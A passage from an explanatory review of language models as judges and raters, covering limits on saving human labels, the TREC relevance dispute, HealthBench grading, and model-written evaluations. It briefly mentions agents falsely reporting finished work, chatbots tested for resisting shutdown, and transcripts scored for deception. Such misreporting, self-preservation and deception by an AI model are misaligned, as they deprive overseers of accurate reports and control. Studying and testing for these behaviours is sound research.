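If the stronger model is right on every question that the judge would get right, using the judge saves almost no human labels. For questions with two possible answers, a human label combined with the judge's verdicts is then worth at most 1.125 human labels alone. Uncorrected verdicts can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the judge answers 80% of the questions correctly, model A answers those and another 5% correctly, and model B answers those and another 10% correctly. When A or B is wrong, it gives the same wrong answer as the judge. A therefore matches the judge on 95% of questions and B on 90%, so the judge ranks A first even though B is more accurate.

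High agreement with people does not guarantee that a judge can reduce the need for human labels. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time, a judge that approved 90% of its answers at random would agree with the truth on 82% of them, and its average score would be correct. But its verdicts would contain no information about which answers were right, so a researcher would save no human labels by using them.

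Dorner and colleagues also calculated the best possible savings on real data. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, the savings factor exceeded two only when leading models of 2024 judged LLaMA-2-7B, a far weaker model. On MT-bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it came close to two for some models but never exceeded it. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts raised the factor throughout, but it stayed below two when the evaluated model was stronger. These judges are now obsolete, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the system it evaluates.

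### Why labelling texts can save more

In the worked example, 200 human labels were worth 490, or 546 with the best weight, which is well over twice as many. The theorem allows this because the model's accuracy of 90% is far above *b*, which is the share of positive texts (here 50%) when the task is to estimate how many texts are positive. The limit would apply to a rare category, however. If only 5% of texts are positive, 95% are negative, and the same proof works with the two labels exchanged, so a model with less than 95% accuracy cannot save more than half the human labels.

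The table compares several cases, assuming the best weight and unlimited model labels.

| Case | What 200 human labels are worth |
|---|---|
| Half the texts positive, model 98% accurate | about 2,550 |
| Half the texts positive, model 90% accurate | about 556 |
| A quarter positive, precision 0.65 and recall 0.83 | about 333 |
| Chatbot right 90% of the time, judge no more accurate | at most 360 |
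| Two possible answers, chatbot right wherever the judge would be | at most 225 |

The first two rows assume equal numbers of errors in both directions. The third uses GPT-4's median precision and recall in the replication by Pangakis and colleagues, so it is a fair guide to what that model could save on an ordinary social science task in 2023. The first row shows how much newer models could save on clear and common categories. In the last two rows, savings can increase only if the judge improves relative to the chatbot.

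The theorem also applies to people. Dorner and colleagues point out that if a crowd's majority vote is less accurate than the model under evaluation, crowd labels are worth little compared with expert labels. Labels that researchers can treat as correct are scarce, and most of the methods here assume that experts supply them. If the experts share a mistake, the corrected estimate will contain it too.

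### Ways round the limit

Each assumption of the theorem suggests a way to do better. The most promising is to make judging easier than answering. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the chatbot, the ceiling rises from two to four, and to twenty if it makes a tenth as many. A judge with a reference solution or a precise rubric may reach that level, even if it could not have answered the question itself. A much stronger judge can also easily evaluate an old or cheap model. The limit is most restrictive for open-ended work by the newest systems.

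The theorem also applies to a panel of judges, since a panel counts as another judge. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models carried about as much information as two to two and a half independent ones. The panel did no better than its best member. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

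The theorem covers only unbiased estimates, so it does not limit a method that accepts a little bias. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the chatbot's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, and use the human labels to rule out implausible values for those error rates. This reduced the mean squared error by up to 9% compared with similar methods. A version that also separated items by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to 30% compared with the best alternative. A 30% reduction is equivalent to having roughly 43% more human labels, which is useful but does not change the scale of the problem. The gains were largest when human labels were few.

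In a revised version of their paper, Dorner and colleagues state the limit for human labels on randomly drawn items, so it may not hold when the items are chosen more carefully. The simplest way to do this is to divide the items into groups and sample from each. When they treated the 57 subjects of the multiple-choice exam as groups and had a weaker model judge a stronger one, no subject exceeded the factor of two. Grouping can still make human labels more informative, with or without a correction. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting this way, using the model's scores to organise a simple human sample, and adding a correction only if the improvement justifies its full cost.

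Developers can save far more labels when they only want to know whether an update has made a system worse. If the old and new versions give the same answer to 90% of questions, those questions cannot contribute to any difference in quality. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) has people label only the items on which the versions differ, which here cuts the number of labels to about a tenth. A judge can direct people to the most suspicious of these items, as long as every disagreement keeps some minimum chance of human review and the program decides whether to request a label before seeing that label. A bad judge then wastes labels but cannot invalidate the conclusion. The method doesn't estimate how good either version is, so a developer who needs that figure still needs labels on the questions that both versions answered alike.

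## Model raters in use

The corrections in the previous section require a random sample of human labels, and finding out whether people who use model raters collect one requires looking at what they do. Their use can show that model raters are feasible and that organisations have adopted them, but not that the ratings are accurate, unless somebody compared them with human ratings.

### Advice to researchers

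Baumann and colleagues searched five databases for work on language models as annotators in social science. They found 1,592 papers and kept 93, published between 2022 and 2025, that test models or give guidance. Of these, 85 recommend using models, at least under some conditions, and 8 advise against it. By the team's count, 48 of the 85 disregard validation. Only a handful mention that labelling errors can lead to false conclusions in later analysis.

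Of the 93 papers, 77 compared models with existing datasets. Even if the other 16 are all among the 48 that disregard validation, at least 32 of those 48 measured a model's performance themselves. They probably count as disregarding validation because they report a good score on their own data without telling readers to check the model on theirs. The replications showed that a good score on one task is weak evidence of how a model will perform on another.

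The review covers papers about the method, so it records what researchers recommend. It does not count how many ordinary studies use model labels, or how many of those studies validate the labels.

### Search results at Bing

Search companies use relevance labels, which record whether a page is useful for a given search, to compare versions of a search engine and to train the part that orders the results. In *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023), a team at Microsoft reports that Bing had used language models, together with expert human labellers, for most of its internal quality measurements since late 2022. The team compared four sources of labels, with typical crowd workers as the baseline.

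| Labeller | Accuracy | Labels produced in the same time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft employees | +24% | 1/100 | 8 times |
| Best crowd workers | +19% | 1/15 | 5 times |
| Typical crowd workers | baseline | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | +28% | 10 times | 1/20 |

Microsoft had an unusually good standard for this comparison because its reference labels came largely from people who judged the results of their own searches and knew what they had been looking for. These people included employees, contractors and members of the public. Their labels formed about 2.5 million pairs in about ten languages, each pairing a better result with a worse one. An employee who labels a stranger's search has to guess what the stranger wanted, so a model can beat the employee on this test.

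Every week, Microsoft also has trained assessors relabel a sample of the items the model recently labelled, and a team investigates any change in how often the assessors and the model disagree. Large changes are rare, and the team has resolved them in the model's favour about as often as in the assessors'. Microsoft repeatedly runs a fixed set of queries through the model to detect sudden shifts.

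The company is reporting on its own system, and outsiders cannot repeat the comparison because the data and prompts are private. Thomas and colleagues also published a test on 3,000 query-document pairs from an older public collection. Across 32 prompts, the model's agreement with the original assessors ranged from a kappa of 0.20 to 0.64. Across 42 paraphrases of the best prompt, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.72. In an earlier study, two groups of trained assessors had reached a kappa of 0.52 on similar material. A model can therefore match trained people at this task, but only with a suitable prompt.

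### The dispute over TREC

The public collection came from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US standards agency NIST has run since the early 1990s. Research teams submit ranked lists of documents for a set of queries. NIST pools the documents near the top of each list, and its assessors judge them. Other researchers then reuse the queries, documents and judgements for years to test new search methods.

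For the 2024 evaluation, the organisers also had GPT-4o judge the documents using UMBRELA, a public reconstruction of Bing's method. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) compares the model's judgements with the human assessors' on 27 queries. The two resulting rankings of the submitted systems had a Kendall's tau of 0.89, meaning they ordered about 94% of pairs the same way. The model was more lenient than the assessors, rejecting about a third of the documents while they rejected half. The rankings did not clearly improve when people edited the model's labels or judged only the documents it had not rejected. The organisers concluded that model judgements can replace manual ones for ranking whole systems.

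Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, disagreed, using the same data. They point out that a few very poor systems make a high tau easy to reach, and that researchers mostly care about the order of the best systems. Among the top 20, tau was only 0.51, so the model reversed about a quarter of the pairs.

Their main objection is circularity. Many search engines now use a language model to reorder their results as a last step. If the evaluation uses the same model, it tests whether the search engine's rankings match that model's judgements. To show this, Clarke's team submitted a system that gathered documents from 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade them, and ranked them by those grades. It came 5th under the model's judgements and 28th under the human assessors'.

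Clarke and Dietz also simulated what would happen if every team did something similar. They reordered all the submissions by UMBRELA's labels and evaluated them again.

| Systems compared | Tau with assessors, original submissions | Tau with assessors, reordered by UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Best 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Best 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Best 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Best 5 | not reported | −0.40 |

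Twelve of the reordered systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 under UMBRELA's labels, but only 0.68 to 0.72 under the human assessors' labels. The reordering had improved the systems by the assessors' labels too, so the model was a good component, but it could no longer measure how good those systems were.

The simulation is an extreme case, since the systems used exactly the labels that were later used to score them. The results for the top five systems are also uncertain, because five systems give only ten pairs to compare, and with 27 queries some of the reversals may be due to chance. But the gap between 0.95 and 0.70 is far too large for chance to explain, and it would appear even if nobody intended to cheat.

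Soboroff (2024), who works at NIST but was giving a personal view, argues more generally in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* that no system can score better than the answer key. If a model writes the key, a search engine that improves on the model loses marks wherever it is right and the model is wrong. Human keys set a ceiling too, but matching human judgement is usually the goal. A similar problem underlies Dorner and colleagues' limit, which concerns cases where the system under test is at least as good as its judge.

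The two sides largely agree on the numbers but disagree about what a high correlation on today's systems implies for future ones. Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, had already warned of circularity, although their own experiment with GPT-3.5 produced a tau of 0.86. Clarke and Dietz have the better argument for collections that others will reuse, because most of the systems used to measure the correlation did not contain the judge. Bing is safer because it keeps collecting labels from searchers and would notice if the model drifted from them.

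TREC still uses both human and model judgements. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation in which several models from different developers judged documents alongside NIST's assessors. The models and assessors again agreed closely on whole systems and less closely on single queries. The assessors had time to judge 22 of the 105 queries, and only three submissions from each group.

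### HealthBench and its grader

Chatbot developers face a similar shortage of assessors when they test open-ended answers, and some use models to mark them. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, contains 5,000 conversations about health. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, and a model, originally GPT-4.1, uses it to mark the answers.

Each criterion in a rubric has a number of points, which are negative for errors and unsafe advice. The grader decides only whether the answer meets each criterion, and then

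score = points for all criteria met / sum of the positive points

Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 5 for asking about medication, and subtracts 8 for recommending a harmful drug. An answer that tells the user to call an ambulance but also recommends the drug scores (10 − 8) / 15, or 0.13. A model's overall score is its average over all conversations.

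To test the grader, OpenAI collected 60,896 physician judgements of whether answers met specific criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. Its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", was 0.709. *MeditronFO* (2026) gives a macro F1 of 0.672 for physicians on the same data, comparing each physician with the others who judged the same item. The grader was also scored against individual physicians, so it did not benefit from a pooled label.

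Neither figure is high. Physicians said "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always said "met" would score about 0.44. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, and the published rates imply a chance-corrected agreement of only about 0.4. Very little of the disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others. It was more likely when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, but genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. Clearer test cases might therefore reduce disagreement a little, although most of it remains unexplained.

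The comparison also covered only 34 criteria, which recur across many conversations. Most HealthBench criteria belong to a single conversation, and agreement may not be as good on those. In *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), two physicians applied case-specific criteria from a Japanese version of HealthBench to the same answers and agreed 75.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. This gives some indication of how well a grader could be expected to do.

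Two graders can match physicians about equally well and still produce different scores. In *MeditronFO*, Google's open model Gemma-4-31B reached a macro F1 of 0.698, almost the same as GPT-4.1. Yet it gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b a score 6.9 points higher than OpenAI had reported with GPT-4.1 as the grader. Its score was 11.6 points higher on the hard questions but 6.4 points lower on the subset that uses the shared criteria. The two teams may have generated slightly different answers, but because the gap changes direction, the results suggest that no single correction would make the graders comparable. Rankings seem more stable. In *MedPsy* (2026), three graders gave clearly different scores but ranked the released versions of one medical model in the same order.

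### Errors that no criterion mentions

Even a perfect grader can check only what the rubric covers. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by planting single errors in answers to HealthBench questions, such as a wrong dose, an invented study or advice to wait when the patient needs help. They left the rest of each answer unchanged and had a model grade both versions. Twelve clinical reviewers examined a sample of 117 pairs and judged in 80% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

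The most common result was a tie between the two versions. With each tie counted as half a win, the original answer won 60% of the time under the rubric, where chance would give 50%. Dosage errors were among the hardest to detect, although the reviewers agreed that they mattered. A physician writing a rubric can anticipate that an answer may recommend the wrong treatment, but can't anticipate every wrong number it might contain.

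Farrow and colleagues repeated the grading with two other models, and ties were still the most common result. The fault is therefore mainly in the rubrics. The earlier comparison with physicians could not have revealed it, because a physician asked whether an answer "recommends seeing a doctor" would say yes, like the model, even if the next sentence recommended a hundred times the safe dose.

A rubric can also penalise correct advice. The Japanese team found criteria in HealthBench that assumed emergency numbers, drugs and guidelines from outside Japan. Rewriting these criteria for Japan changed 17.7% of the grader's verdicts on them, while regrading the same answers with unchanged criteria changed 7.3%. The ranking of 18 models stayed broadly the same (a tau of 0.82), so a developer looking only at the ranking would have missed most of the problem.

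One remedy is to let the grader look things up. Farrow and colleagues had a program split answers into claims and search for evidence on each. The program caught about 78% of the planted errors in pairs that had received equal scores under the rubric. But it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers, and nobody checked how many of those flags were justified.

Judges need outside evidence even more when they assess agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using software. An agent may report that it has saved a file when it hasn't, and a judge that reads only the report cannot tell. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviews judges that open files, run code or search for sources before deciding. In its comparison of five such judges on common benchmarks, the gains over ordinary judges were uneven. Those benchmarks mostly test whether a judge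 shares people's preferences, so they may not reward a judge for finding a missing file.

### A language-teaching benchmark from 2026

*L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) applied the rubric method to 1,000 tasks in teaching English as a second language, such as planning a lesson or giving feedback on a learner's mistakes. People and AI wrote the tasks together, and 221 practitioners from 45 countries rated samples of them for realism. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged each criterion as pass or fail, with an expert answer for comparison.

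The team checked the judge on 326 criteria, and it agreed with the practitioners' majority 92.3% of the time (a kappa of 0.75). Agreement among the practitioners had an alpha of only 0.36. Edgell and colleagues warn against comparing the kappa with the alpha, because only the kappa uses a majority label.

Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 85.5%, ahead of GPT 5.4 with 84.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 83.4%. The judge comes from the same developer as the winner. Marking single criteria against a reference answer leaves less room for self-preference than choosing the better of two essays. But the judge differed from the practitioners on 7.7% of criteria, and if those errors slightly favoured Claude, they could account for its 1.4-point lead. The team has left a full test for self-preference to later work, and acknowledges that the differences between the top three may be smaller than the benchmark's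 systematic errors. The 35-point gap between first and last place is too large for such errors to explain.

### Tests written by models

In most of these benchmarks, people still decided what to ask. Perez, Ringer and colleagues at Anthropic had models do this as well in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). Their models wrote 154 datasets, many of which test for a particular trait, such as a desire to avoid being shut down. Each question in these datasets came with a label for the answer that would show the trait. Crowd workers rated the questions as highly relevant and agreed with 90 to 100% of the labels.

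This is good evidence that models can write clear questions with correct labels. But the workers saw only the questions the models had written, so their ratings could not show which aspects of a trait the questions missed. The ratings also could not show whether a chatbot that says it would resist being shut down would actually do so.

Two later tools from Anthropic test behaviour in longer conversations. In Petri, released in October 2025, one model plays the user and simulates software tools, while another reads the transcripts and scores them for signs of deception and other problems. Bloom, released two months later, starts from a description of one behaviour, generates situations that might trigger it, runs them and scores the results.

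Anthropic compared Bloom's scores with human scores on 40 transcripts, using 11 models as judges. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.75. With so few transcripts, the true figure for Opus could plausibly be between about 0.75 and 0.92. Bloom reports the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10. A judge that scored every conversation a point too high could greatly inflate that share without changing its rank correlation.

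Humans can review more of what a model writes. For the Japanese version of HealthBench, GPT-5.5 drafted adapted criteria with sources, and specialist physicians chose between the draft, a plain translation and their own wording. They accepted the draft for 81% of criteria and rewrote 4% from scratch. Two other physicians reviewed the resulting criteria without knowing who had written each one. At least one of them objected to 5% of the model's drafts, 7% of the specialists' rewrites and 14% of the plain translations. This task was easier than the one Perez and colleagues gave their models, because GPT-5.5 was adapting rubrics that physicians had already written.

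### One family as author, candidate and examiner

The risk grows when the same family of models writes the questions, answers them and marks the answers. Self-preference is part of the risk, but related models may also share the same errors, in which case each step fails to catch the mistake made in the one before.

Suppose a test has 100 questions, and the models in a model family share false beliefs about the answers to 10 of them. The family's newest model gets those 10 wrong and a rival gets them right. Each model answers 72 of the other 90 correctly, so the true scores are 72 for the family's model and 82 for the rival. If the author put the false beliefs into the answer key, or the examiner relies on them when marking, the family's model scores 82 and the rival scores 72.

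A human check helps only if it tests the shared belief. Someone who checks whether the examiner applied the key correctly will find no fault with any of the 10 questions. An expert who answers a random sample of questions without seeing the key would probably find the problem. It also helps to use models from several developers, as the 2025 TREC organisers did to judge documents. A model-written test can still reveal problems, because a transcript in which a chatbot deceives a user is evidence no matter who wrote the scenario. The scores are less trustworthy when a developer uses them to show that a problem is absent or that its own model is the best.

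### Changes in rating work

According to Microsoft's account, the company relied heavily on crowd workers for labelling at Bing for years. By 2023 a model produced most of the labels, searchers supplied the reference labels, and trained assessors checked samples. Thomas and colleagues do not say how many crowd workers lost work as a result.

In September 2025, Wired reported that GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, had laid off more than 200 people who evaluated and improved Google's AI products. Internal documents seen by Wired indicated that GlobalLogic was using raters' work to train a system that would rate answers automatically. The documents are evidence of a plan to automate rating, but they don't establish that automation caused the layoffs, which came during a dispute over pay and working conditions.

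In the same month, Business Insider reported that Elon Musk's company xAI had dismissed about 500 of the people who labelled data for its chatbot Grok. Most were generalists, and the company told staff that it would increase its number of specialist tutors tenfold. This is the clearer example of a move towards expert work, but xAI did not say in its announcement that a model would take over what the generalists had done.

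Neither report compares the dismissed workers' ratings with whatever replaced them. A company may automate a task because the model is better, or because it is cheaper and good enough, and layoffs don't show which reason applied. Turkopticon's concern about livelihoods applies either way.

The 2026 benchmarks also depend on physicians, teachers and other specialists, which fits a shift towards expert judgement. They are weaker evidence about paid employment, since the clinicians who reviewed the errors planted by Farrow and colleagues were volunteers.
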